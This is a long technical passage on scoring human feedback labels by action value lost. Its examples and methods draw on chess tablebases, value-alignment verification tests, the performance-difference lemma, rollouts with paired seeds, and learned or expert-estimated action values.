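Some chess positions have known values, so there is no need to estimate them. Computers have solved every position with at most six pieces by working backwards from the end of the game, producing a table, called a tablebase, that gives the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used it to study human mistakes. They count a move as a blunder if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Under this definition, every other move is acceptable.

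Anderson and colleagues preferred the tablebase to an ordinary chess program because a program may rank one move above another even though both lead to the same result. Disagreeing with its top-ranked move therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, and a match rate misleads for much the same reason. The tablebase is limited too, because it assumes a perfect opponent. Two moves may both lead to a draw against perfect play, but a human opponent may be more likely to make a mistake after one of them. Anderson and colleagues mention this possibility but treat the two moves as equally good.

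The data came from about 200 million amateur games played online and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. After leaving out lost positions, where no move can make things worse, the researchers had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones. For each position they counted the legal moves (n) and how many of those were blunders (b), and they also left out positions with b = 0.

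For a given n, players generally blundered more often as b increased. In positions with only one good move, players also blundered more often when there were more wrong moves to choose from, even though the good move in such positions is often obvious, such as the only way to recapture a piece.

The ratio b/n is the probability that a player who picks a move at random will blunder. It predicted blunders better than skill did. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than much stronger amateurs, rated 1800, did in positions where b/n was 0.2 higher. Even players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at b/n = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, b/n alone distinguished them with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for the two players' ratings.

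Set-based scores can be misleading for comparing annotators who labelled different states, because the annotator with the higher score may have had more acceptable actions to choose from.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The answer key was certainly right in these positions, although scorers sometimes take disagreement among experts as a sign that the key is wrong.

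### Correcting for chance

The chance that a random guess is acceptable in a given state is the number of acceptable actions divided by the number of available ones. In the running example with exact ties, this chance is two thirds in s1 and s3 and one third in the other states, which averages 47 percent. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average rises to 67 percent. B scores 80 percent either way, but this is less impressive with the tolerance because random guessing comes closer to that score.

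One common correction compares the improvement over guessing with the largest improvement possible:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With exact ties, A and B both get (0.80 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.63. With the 2-point tolerance, A gets 1 and B gets 0.4. States where every action is acceptable, such as s4 under the 2-point tolerance, add equally to the score and to the chance rate, so they don't affect the result. They shouldn't affect it, since nobody can get them wrong.

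This correction doesn't remove all the effects of difficulty. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model described the blunder rates quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The probability of a blunder is then

b / (c(n − b) + b)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. Under this model, a typical amateur blunders about 6 percent of the time when half the available moves are blunders, and 37.5 percent of the time when nine out of ten are. The corrected score falls from 0.88 to 0.58, although the player's skill is the same. So if annotators faced states of different difficulty, a scorer with enough labels would do better to estimate c for each person than to rely on the corrected score.

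Random guessing is also a rather weak baseline. Someone who answers Right in all five states of the running example gets 4 out of 5 with exact ties, the same score as A and B. With the 2-point tolerance, that person gets 5 out of 5 without reading the questions. A scorer should therefore report the best constant answer's score and, if it is this high, add states where other actions are correct.

### Tests that accept any optimal action

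The same kind of marking can show whether a trained system has learned what its designers want. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test. The tester has a reward function, picks a small number of states, and asks the system what it would do in each. The system passes if every action it names is optimal, so a system that always acts optimally can't fail, whichever of several equally good actions it prefers.

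A bad system may also pass. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of questions can rule this out if the system sometimes chooses at random and the tester can see only the actions it chooses. Asking more questions makes a lucky pass less likely, while larger acceptable sets make it more likely. In the running example, a random answerer has a 1.6 percent chance of getting all five states right under exact ties and a 9.9 percent chance under the 2-point tolerance.

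A tester can also reduce the risk by choosing the states well. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on grids of different sizes:

- The first picks *critical states*, where the best action is worth much more than the average action. It needed more and more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated, because many of the questions tested the same thing.
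- The second asks about states along a few routes chosen because they would be especially informative to someone trying to work out the reward function. It was nearly always right and needed fewer questions than the critical states did.
- The third works out which comparisons between actions are needed to pin down the reward function and asks only about the states they come from. It used the fewest questions of the three but let through more bad systems than the second.

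All three need a known reward function. In a small pilot on simulated driving, Brown and colleagues instead built a test from their own preferences between pairs of drives. It judged systems correctly at most 72 percent of the time. That figure is uncertain because they decided which systems were good by checking whether one drive looked reasonable.

In the running example, a tester could call a state critical if its best action is worth at least 12 points more than the average. Only s2 and s5 qualify. A fails the test because of s2 and B because of s5, so a loss of 1 point and a loss of 85 get the same verdict.

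A tolerance would let A pass, but it wouldn't distinguish between the remaining mistakes. Anderson and colleagues' model treats all blunders alike, although with the usual scoring of 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, turning a win into a loss loses twice as much as turning it into a draw. In s5, with a tolerance of 2 points, an annotator who says Wait gives up 5 points and one who says Left gives up 85, but if they both get the other four states right, both score 4 out of 5.

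## Calculating the value a label gives up

Value lost distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, both of which a set-based score treats alike. When a label names an action, the calculation is a single subtraction. Approvals, rejections and corrections also require deciding what the person endorsed.

### Named actions

A named action loses V*(s) − Q*(s,a). Applied to the ten labels of the running example, this gives:

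| State | A's answer | Value lost | B's answer | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Right | 0 | Left | 0 |
| s2 | Left | 1 | Right | 0 |
| s3 | Right | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| s4 | Left | 0 | Left | 0 |
| s5 | Right | 0 | Left | 85 |
| Total | | 1 | | 85 |
| Mean | | 0.2 | | 17 |

Someone who picks an action at random in each state loses an average of 12.3 points per label. B loses more than that, even though B matches the reference action 80 percent of the time. This result depends on a single label, the one for s5, so it is only as reliable as the action values for that state.

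### Approvals and rejections

An approval endorses the action the learner took, so it loses as much as naming that action would. For a rejection, the definition yields a rule if the scorer assumes that the learner will take the best action the person has left open:

value lost by rejecting a = V*(s) − the largest Q*(s,b) over all actions b other than a

These are the losses for every possible approval and rejection in the running example:

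| | Approve Left | Approve Right | Approve Wait | Reject Left | Reject Right | Reject Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s5 | 85 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Rejecting one of two tied actions, such as Left in s1, loses nothing because the other is still available. A wrong rejection loses at most the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up.

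That makes rejections look much safer than approvals. Someone who approves all 15 combinations of state and action loses 184 points, while someone who rejects all 15 loses only 7 and tells the learner nothing. To prevent this, the scorer should take all of a person's rejections in a state together and compare V*(s) with the value of the best action the person has not rejected. In s1, rejecting either Left or Right alone loses nothing, but rejecting both leaves only Wait and loses 30. If a person rejects every action in a state, no score is possible, and the scorer should report how often that happened.

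The rule also assumes that the learner will find the best remaining action, which is risky if rejections push it towards untried moves, as they may have done in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man games. A scorer who expects this can assume instead that the learner picks at random among the open actions, and compare their average value before and after the rejection. In s1 the average is 80. Rejecting Left lowers it to 75, so a rejection that looked harmless now loses 5 points, while rejecting Wait raises it to 90. The best-remaining rule is suitable if the learner will try the alternatives anyway; otherwise the averaging rule is better.

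Approvals raise a different problem, because people also approve actions that are merely close to the best. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, built a learner around this habit. Earlier methods assumed that a trainer approves only the optimal action. He and colleagues instead assume that the chance of approval falls gradually with the distance between the learner's action a and the trainer's preferred action λ:

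P(approval) = μ · exp(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the chance that the trainer approves the preferred action, and σ measures how tolerant the trainer is. With σ = 1, an action one step from the preferred one gets 61 percent as many approvals as the preferred action, and an action two steps away gets 14 percent as many.

He and colleagues tested the learner with 40 students, who taught it how bright they wanted a lamp while reading, watching videos and talking. There were ten brightness levels, and neighbouring levels were hard to tell apart. The learner needed 6.0 steps per situation on average, compared with 8.2 for an earlier program that assumed people approve only the best action. Students who set the level themselves needed 7.9, because they had to compare similar levels before they knew which one they preferred. The gap between the two programs is only indirect evidence about how people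 approve, since the programs also differed in other ways. For instance, the learner adjusted σ to each person, while the earlier program used a fixed error rate of 10 percent.

If people do approve this way, a match rate counts many of their approvals as errors, while scoring by value lost penalizes them only slightly. But the scorer needs to know how much worse the neighbouring action is, and its distance from the best action doesn't determine that. Because He and colleagues could not measure how uncomfortable a student was at the wrong brightness, they used the squared distance from the preferred level, which treats being two levels off as four times as bad as being one level off. Their model also assumes that each state has a single best action and that the actions lie along a line. Neither assumption holds in s1, where Left and Right tie.

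In simulations of another task, in which a trainer teaches a virtual dog where to stand to catch rats, they found a case where distance increased without a loss of value. When they raised the number of states to six, the learned policy was further from the optimal one, but the dog caught as many rats per step as before. They concluded that the policy was worse but that this hardly mattered. The policy may not have been worse at all, because their distance measure sums squared differences over the states, so it tends to grow with the number of states even if the typical error stays the same.

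Whether people approve an action also depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which had to walk to a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. Each of three groups first watched the dog behave the same way twice. One group saw it walk straight through the forbidden cells, another saw it take a safe detour, and the third saw it take the shortest safe route. On the third attempt, every group saw the dog take the detour and rated each step from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step was 9.8 in the group that had seen the dog cross forbidden cells, −18.3 in the group that had seen the detour, and −10.8 in the group that had seen the shortest safe route.

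The step loses the same value in all three groups, but one group tended to approve it and the other two tended to punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues, who designed COACH, explain this by the action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. This explanation doesn't fit the middle group very well, because repeating its usual detour gives a dog an advantage of about zero, yet that dog got the lowest marks of all. People seem to compare the learner both with its past behaviour and with what it could have done.

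A scorer can allow for this by giving each approval two numbers, the value lost relative to the best action and the change relative to what the learner does now. Suppose the learner always goes Left in s5 and is optimal everywhere else. Wait is then 80 points better than the learner's current action and 5 points worse than the best one. If the learner already goes Right, Wait is 5 points worse than its current action. The value lost is 5 in both cases, but if the trainer was judging Wait against the learner's current behavior, only the second approval is a mistake.

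### Corrections

Corrections always need these two numbers, because a correction replaces one action with another. If the learner took a and the person changed it to b, then

value gained = Q*(s,b) − Q*(s,a)

value still lost = V*(s) − Q*(s,b)

A correction's gain and its remaining loss add up to what the learner's original action lost. In s5, changing Left to Wait gains 80 points and still loses 5. In s4, changing Wait to Right gains 1 and still loses 1. A correction that replaces an action with a worse one has a negative gain.

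Neither the gain nor the value still lost is enough alone. The gain depends heavily on how badly the learner was doing, so a person who corrects a beginner can achieve large gains with mediocre advice. The value still lost is the same whether the person moved the learner from 10 points to 90 or from 94 to 90. Dividing the gain by the loss of the original action gives the share of the mistake that the person repaired, which is 80/85, or 94 percent, for the correction from Left to Wait. That share is undefined if the original action was already optimal, and any correction then can only lose value or leave it unchanged.

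### What the losses add up to

Losses add up exactly even for a learner that will go on making mistakes, although each loss is calculated assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. This follows from the performance-difference lemma. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves it step by step for any two policies and credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the lemma is needed only for comparing a policy with an optimal one.

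Let π be a single policy, V^π(s) its expected return from state s, and Q^π(s,a) the expected return from taking a in s and following π afterwards. Starting in s₀, the policy takes action a₀. Its total loss splits into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀,a₀)] + E[Q*(s₀,a₀) − Q^π(s₀,a₀)]

The left-hand part is the value lost by a₀. In the right-hand part, both terms include the same immediate reward, so it cancels. What remains is the difference in how the policies continue from the next state, s₁:

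E[Q*(s₀,a₀) − Q^π(s₀,a₀)] = γE[V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁)]

This is the original problem again, one step later and multiplied by γ. Splitting it in the same way gives the value lost by a₁ plus a remainder from s₂, and so on. After n steps the remainder carries a factor of γⁿ, which shrinks to nothing. Writing ℓₜ for the value lost at step t, V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ), the result is

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

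The average E is taken over the states and actions that π produces. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the sum stops at the last step, and the identity also holds without discounting.

The left-right exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook confirms this. With γ = 0.9, going left loses 0.8. An agent that always goes left makes this choice every second step, so its total loss is 0.8 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, which equals the difference in returns. This sum counts each mistake once, at the step where it happens. If the scorer included all later mistakes in the loss for the first "left", and did the same at every later step, it would count the same mistakes many times.

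The identity therefore lets a scorer calculate the total loss of a learner that copies the labels exactly by adding up the value the labels lose, with each state weighted by how often that learner visits it. The means of 0.2 for A and 17 for B weight all five states equally, and weighting by visits can reverse their ranking. Suppose a learner that copies either of them reaches s2 in half of its decisions and s5 in one out of a thousand. Ignoring discounting, it loses an average of 0.5 points per decision by copying A and 0.085 by copying B. B's mistake is worse for the learner only if s2 comes up less than 85 times as often as s5.

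Scorers often have labels only from states that an expert visited. Even if those labels lose no value, a learner trained on them may do badly in other states. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even in some tasks with only two steps, an optimal expert, and two candidates for the expert's action values, any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations needs a number of them that grows in proportion to the number of states. In the same tasks, a learner that can ask the expert questions needs only one answer, in a state outside the expert's usual path.

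Their own algorithm, OVI, collects the expert's answers along the learner's path and weights losses by the states the learner visits, as the identity requires. It measures those losses using the expert's action values instead of the optimal ones. In one simulated task with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI closed the gap to the expert's return much faster than DAgger, which also asks the expert along the way but tries to copy its actions. OVI's behaviour stayed as different from the expert's as it had been at the start, so a match rate would have shown no progress.

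Weighting by the learner's visits also has a drawback, because a poor learner may seldom reach the states where good advice would help most. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain length of 50, a learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. A label for the last state before the goal therefore has almost no weight, although a competent learner would pass through that state every time. The identity measures the loss of one fixed policy, not how much a label could help that policy improve. For that second purpose, Kakade and Langford preferred to weight the states more evenly.

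### Scoring a whole stretch of behaviour

People often judge several seconds of behaviour at once instead of a single action. The optimality gap that Metz and colleagues tried for simulated ratings scores such a segment as a whole. For a segment that starts in s₀, collects rewards r₀ to r_(H−1) over H steps, and ends in s_H, it is

gap = V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H))

V is the state value estimated by a trained expert program. The formula starts with the return the expert could expect from the start of the segment, then subtracts what the segment earned and what the expert could still earn from its end. For one round of going left in the textbook exercise, the optimal value at the start is 9.47. The segment earns 1 and then 0, and ends back at the start, which is worth 0.81 × 9.47 = 7.67 after discounting. The gap is 9.47 − 1 − 7.67 = 0.8, the same as the value lost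 by "left".

The agreement isn't a coincidence. The gap equals the sum over all steps of

γᵗ (V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁))

because every value between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) uses this cancellation for a short proof of the performance-difference lemma that works with any function V. If V is the optimal state value and nothing in the task is random, each term is the discounted value lost at that step, so the gap is the total value lost over the segment.

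Metz and colleagues turned small gaps into high ratings. A scorer can instead use the gaps to check a person's ratings, by converting the gaps of a set of segments to the rating scale and comparing the two. Metz and colleagues decided against marking a segment down wherever its actions differed from the expert's. That would penalize other solutions that a human annotator might recognize as good, including segments that are better than the expert's own behaviour. Ratings based on the gap are high for such segments, because their gaps are small or even negative.

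A negative gap means that the segment did better than the expert's values predicted. This can easily happen because none of the experts was optimal. Metz and colleagues trained five experts in the same way to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and the experts' average returns ranged from about 3,100 to 5,860. A segment of the best expert's behaviour could well have a negative gap when calculated with the worst expert's values. The researchers dropped the weakest expert and averaged the gaps over the other four, which reduces the effect of errors in the estimated values but doesn't make the experts optimal.

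The paper also proves a lemma for tasks with a fixed number of steps: if the expert is optimal, the gap equals the segment's expected regret. This result holds more generally than the proof shows. The proof defines regret as the reward that optimal actions would have earned during the segment, minus the reward the segment earned, and it assumes that both end in the same state. Suppose a car speeds towards a brick wall and the segment stops just before the crash. The segment may have lost no reward yet, in which case its regret by that definition is zero, but its gap is large because V(s_H) is very low. The cancellation shows that the gap should be large, since driving towards the wall had already given up the value.

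For tasks without a fixed end, Metz and colleagues say that the lemma fails because the sums are infinite. With γ below 1 they are finite, and the cancellation works for a segment of any length. What went wrong in practice was the estimated values. In simulated walking and running, which standard training programs treat as endless, the values at the start and end of a segment were often almost the same, except after a catastrophic failure such as a fall. Suppose every state has the same estimated value V. With γ = 0.99 and segments of 50 steps, the gap is then

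V − 0.605V − discounted rewards = 0.395V − discounted rewards

The first term is the same for every segment, so ranking segments by their gap is the same as ranking them by the reward they collected. The measure therefore no longer accounts for a difficult start. If a robot has just stumbled and recovers perfectly, its rewards are low for a while, and a person who rates the recovery highly appears to be wrong. Metz and colleagues thought the gap was more promising in games where rewards are rare, because most short segments there earn about the same reward and their returns are little help in comparing them.

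The gap is also useful for corrections of whole segments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the value of the start state cancels when two segments begin in the same state. The value gained by a correction is therefore the difference in discounted rewards plus the discounted difference between the values of the two end states. Metz and colleagues' rule for keeping simulated corrections ignores the end states, so it would accept a correction that makes a robot lunge forward and fall just after the segment ends, and would reject one that gives up a little speed to regain balance.

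### Poor choices and bad luck

In a random environment, the gap also includes luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, separate the two. For a single step from s to s′ with reward r, and with γ added, their calculation is

V*(s) − (r + γV*(s′)) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] + [Q*(s,a) − (r + γV*(s′))]

The left-hand bracket is the value lost by the choice. The right-hand bracket is bad luck, or how far the outcome fell short of the action's average. It is negative when the outcome was lucky and averages zero over many repetitions. Knox and colleagues subtract it, which leaves only the value lost at each step.

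Buying a lottery ticket is a poor choice that sometimes turns out well. Suppose a ticket costs 2 points and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 1,000. Buying it is worth −1 point on average and not buying it is worth 0, so recommending it always loses 1 point of expected value. If the ticket loses, the gap between the value of not buying and the actual result is 2 points, 1 from the choice and 1 from bad luck. If it wins, the gap is −998, with 1 from the choice and −999 from good luck. Scoring by outcome could therefore give the recommendation the best mark in the dataset when the ticket wins.

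Averaging over many outcomes eventually removes the effect of luck, but this can take a long time. Nine out of ten samples of 100 tickets contain no winner, and each of those puts the loss at 2 points instead of 1. There is no reason to use outcomes if the action values are known. If they aren't, a negative gap could mean that the segment was lucky, that it was better than the expert, or that the expert's values are wrong. Repeating the same action from the same state helps distinguish luck from the other two explanations.

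Trainers may also be judging luck. He and colleagues expect them to approve a poor action when it happens to pay off, which could happen often in their rat-catching task. The rat appears at one of six points, most often at or near the best place for the dog to stand, and the dog is more likely to catch a rat that appears closer to it. If the best place is the third of the six, a dog standing there catches the rat 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a dog at the fourth. Approving the fourth place therefore loses 0.16 rats on average. But in 30 percent of attempts, the rat appears closer to the fourth place than to the third, so a trainer who has seen only a few attempts cannot reliably tell that the third is better.

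The value lost for that trainer is 0.16 whether the approval came from a lucky catch or from a mistaken belief about where rats appear. To find out which, a scorer can compare how often the trainer approves the same action in the same state after good and bad outcomes. A person who judges the decision should approve it about equally often in both cases. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If the aim is to learn which action was right, it seems safer to ask for the label before showing how the action turned out.

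## Where the action values come from

The running example has so far used action values that were given. In practice someone has to calculate or estimate them, and any error in the values becomes an error in the score, so a good label may appear to lose a lot of value or a bad one may appear to lose none. The most reliable source is an exact solution of the task, followed by simulated outcomes, values that a program has learned, and expert judgement. The better sources are less likely to be available for more realistic tasks.

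### Solving the task exactly

A computer can solve a task exactly if the task has few enough states and its rewards, transition probabilities, and γ are all known. The program starts with a guess at the value of every state and uses these guesses to estimate Q*(s,a) for every action in every state. The largest action value in each state becomes the new guess for that state, and the program repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The final values cover every action, including those nobody would choose, so they can be used to score any label that names an action.

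This method, dynamic programming, has no random error, but its answer is exact only for the rules in the program. A wrong number in those rules may or may not change the recommended action. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a factory blends candy for the highest profit. With the correct prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, the solver calculates $3,250 but recommends the same blend, so anyone who follows it loses nothing. With an outdated price for maltose, it calculates $5,110 and recommends a different blend. Someone who doesn't know which maltose price is right can't avoid the risk of losing profit, because every blend falls at least 9.3 percent short of the best profit under one of the two prices.

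Exact values also let a scorer exclude near-ties from a match rate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses small tasks with exact solutions, separately reports agreement on cases where one action is best by at least 0.02. It selects these cases using only the solver's values, so the answers under test can't influence the selection.

Larger planning problems often defeat the solver. It then stops with the best plan it has found and a proof that no plan can be better than some limit. Suppose the best plan found is worth 90 points and the limit is 96. A label that endorses a plan worth 85 loses between 5 and 11 points, and one that endorses the 90-point plan loses between 0 and 6. In general, if V*(s) lies between L and U, and the value of the endorsed action lies between l and u, then

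lowest possible value lost = L − u, or 0 if that is negative

highest possible value lost = U − l

Tang, Fan and colleagues use intervals in a similar way. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, tests whether AI planners ask people for missing facts, so its "regret labels" measure the loss that can result from not knowing a fact, rather than the loss from a piece of human feedback. In 41 of the 43 tasks, a solver proved the optimum and the regret labels are exact. In the other two, the labels are intervals, and a fact counts as relevant only if the lower end is above zero. For plans in those two tasks, however, the benchmark measures the loss against the best known solution. This gives only the lower end of the interval, so the true loss may be larger.

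Not knowing the optimum matters less when comparing annotators, because V*(s) is the same for everyone who labels that state. If one person endorses the 90-point plan and another the 85-point plan, the intervals for their losses overlap, but the second person still loses exactly 5 points more.

### Simulating each action

If a task is too large to solve, the scorer may be able to try each action in a simulator. The scorer resets the simulator to the labelled state, takes the action, and then follows some policy to the end. Each run is a *rollout*, and the average return of many rollouts estimates the action value. This requires a reward function, a policy for the later steps, and a simulator that can restart from any labelled state.

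The errors are random and shrink slowly. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the scorer wants to distinguish two actions whose values differ by 1 point. The average of n rollouts has a standard error of 20/√n, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of

20 × √(2/n)

For a 1-point difference between two actions to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the difference has to be 0.5, so n is 2 × 40² = 3,200 rollouts per action. Even then, the estimate of a true 1-point difference has only an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because it falls below 1 as often as above. A 10-point difference takes only 32 rollouts per action, so detecting a large mistake takes far fewer rollouts than settling a near-tie.

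Using the same random seed for both actions reduces the number of rollouts needed. The seed is the starting number that fixes the stream of random numbers a simulator uses to generate chance events. With the same seed, both actions face similar chance events, and most of the effect cancels when the scorer subtracts one return from the other. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) uses these paired simulator returns as its reference values. If the two returns have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the number of rollouts per action falls to 3,200 × (1 − ρ), which is 320 at ρ = 0.9.

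Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured such correlations in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a basic income. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across 22 seeds, which would reduce 3,200 rollouts to between 1,000 and about 20. In one comparison, basic income lowered the index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95 percent interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma compared the runs seed by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 with the pairing ignored. But each seed applied to a whole training run, so the correlation between two single actions could be quite different.

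Sharing seeds can also increase the number of rollouts needed. If one action bets on heads and the other on tails, the same coin toss makes one win whenever the other loses. The correlation between their returns is −1, and the scorer needs 6,400 rollouts per action instead of the 3,200 it needs with independent seeds.

A more common problem is that the two simulations draw random numbers in a different order after different actions, so a number that makes a tool fail in one run may decide something unrelated in the other. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, avoided this while training a language model to use office software with random faults. He tied each random number to a particular event, such as the second request for the same record, regardless of what had happened before it. Sharing random numbers then removes the variance from the environment but not from the policy's own random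 choices. If the environment accounts for three quarters of the variance, the scorer needs 800 rollouts instead of 3,200 for the same precision. It should still draw a new seed for every pair of rollouts, because reusing one seed would repeat the same random events instead of averaging over different ones.

### The bias in picking the best estimate

Estimating V*(s) by the largest estimated action value gives too high a value on average, because the largest estimate tends to come from an action whose rollouts went well by chance.

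In s1 of the running example, Left and Right are both worth 90. Suppose their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The larger estimate exceeds 90 by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average. The estimate for Left alone averages 90, so a label that endorses Left appears to lose 0.56σ on average, although it loses nothing. With 100 rollouts per action and returns that have a standard deviation of 20 points, σ is 2 and the apparent loss is 1.1 points, slightly more than the real loss from A's slip in s2. With ten tied actions instead of two, the apparent loss would be 3.1 points.

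Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the apparent losses are never negative and so can't cancel out. A thousand harmless labels in states like s1 would seem to lose about 1,100 points in total.

To remedy this, the scorer splits the rollouts in half. It uses one half to choose the best action and the other to value both that action and the labelled one. The errors in the second half are independent of the choice, so the average loss in s1 is zero, as it should be. Some individual losses will be negative, and the scorer has to keep them, since rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the rollouts.

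When the actions aren't tied, splitting makes losses look too small. In s2, Right is 1 point better than Left. With 50 rollouts of each action in each half, Left looks better in the first half about 40 percent of the time. On average, A's label therefore appears to lose 0.6 points instead of 1, and B's label appears to gain 0.4 points instead of losing nothing. The difference between A and B is still exactly 1 point.

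Anyone who writes an answer key from estimated action values can also calculate how much worse the key's action might be than the best one. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) gives a short proof for the case where the scorer estimates how much better or worse each action is than one fixed reference action. If every estimate is within e points of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e points worse than the best action. The worst case occurs when an inferior action is overestimated by e points and the best action is underestimated by e points.

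### What happens after the labelled action

A rollout needs a continuation policy for the steps after the labelled action, and the choice of this policy can matter more than all the noise. Suppose two routes are worth 10 points each to a learner that follows them perfectly. One of them runs beside a pit for four steps, and falling in is worth −10. Under optimal continuation, a label recommending either route loses nothing. But if the learner has a 10 percent chance of falling in at each of the four steps, it gets past the pit with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The route is then worth

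0.656 × 10 + 0.344 × (−10) ≈ 3.1

and a label that recommends it loses 6.9 points.

The choice of continuation can also change which recommendation scores better. If the safe route is a little longer and worth 9, a person who recommends it loses 1 point under optimal continuation. But the safe route is the better advice for a learner that slips more than about 1.3 percent of the time at each step beside the pit.

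Optimal continuation is suitable for judging labels used to train a learner that will eventually become competent. The learner's current policy is more realistic for judging advice it will follow now, but a label's score then changes as the learner improves. Losses calculated with an imperfect continuation policy also don't add up to the learner's total loss, because each one already includes the effects of later mistakes. If the two policies lead to different verdicts, the scorer should report both.

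A continuation policy that can do the task in only one way causes a less obvious error. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, taking over when it was failing or making too little progress. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function, and used them to score about 40,000 steps of human control. The only reward came at the goal, so an action's value shows how many steps, n, remain, because it is proportional to γⁿ. They divided n after the person's action by n after the reference action. The average ratio was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for separate human demonstrations, compared with 1.00 by construction for the reference policy.

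Taken literally, the ratio means that a typical intervention step more than tripled the time to the goal. This is hard to believe, because the measure assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, so a small movement the wrong way should usually add only the steps needed to undo it. Dropping an object adds more, and close to the goal a few wasted steps can triple the remaining time, but errors in the value function may well account for part of the ratio. Teegavarapu and colleagues believe that people and the robot's final policy often had different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. True action values would give full credit to both grasps, because they assume the best continuation for each. If the reference policy has only learned to grasp from the left, its action values may underrate a good approach from the right. Some of the human error measured in this study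 may therefore be a penalty on good alternatives, which is also a problem with the match rate.

Even by this measure, most corrections helped. The human action had a higher value than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of them, depending on the person.

### Learned action values

The values in *Q-OIL* came from a neural network trained to predict returns from states and actions. Training such a network takes a lot of experience with known rewards, but it can then value thousands of labels in seconds. Its errors are harder to detect than those of rollouts, because the network outputs the same wrong value every time.

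*Digi-Q* (2025), a method for training agents that operate devices through the screen, compares four ways to learn action values. One network, fitted directly to observed returns, gave estimates that were often wrong and bore little relation to human judgement of which actions were good. Another learned how good each state was, but its estimates barely depended on the action. If those values were used to score labels, every label would lose almost nothing, and a careless annotator would get a nearly perfect score. A third could distinguish some actions, but not clicks on different parts of the same screen. Only the full method's values agreed well with human judgement. Such agreement is a reasonable check when training an agent but a poor one when scoring people, because values chosen for agreeing with people will make their scores too high.

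The experts that Metz and colleagues trained to simulate feedback also made errors, with some slightly overestimating returns and others underestimating them. Metz and colleagues considered this acceptable because human labels are noisy too. That may be reasonable when the aim is to simulate human labels, but a scorer who uses the same estimates counts the networks' mistakes against the people giving feedback. Averaging several networks, as Metz and colleagues did, removes only the errors that the networks don't share.

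A better check is to run rollouts for a sample of states, especially those where a label appears to lose a lot of value. With returns that vary by 20 points, a few rollouts would confirm or refute the loss of 85 for B's label in s5.

### Panels of experts

Without a simulator or enough recorded experience, a scorer can ask experts how good each action is. The experts have to grade every available action, not just name the best one, and their grades have to mean the same thing in every state. For example, they could estimate the chance of recovery, which can be added up across patients, unlike a rating such as "four out of five". They also shouldn't know which action the annotator chose.

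Some of the experts' error shows up as disagreement between them. If five experts' estimates of an action have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and a label for one of two tied actions will appear to lose 2.5 points on average. Having some experts choose the best action and others value it helps in the same way as splitting the rollouts. A mistake that all the experts share can't be detected this way because it produces no disagreement.

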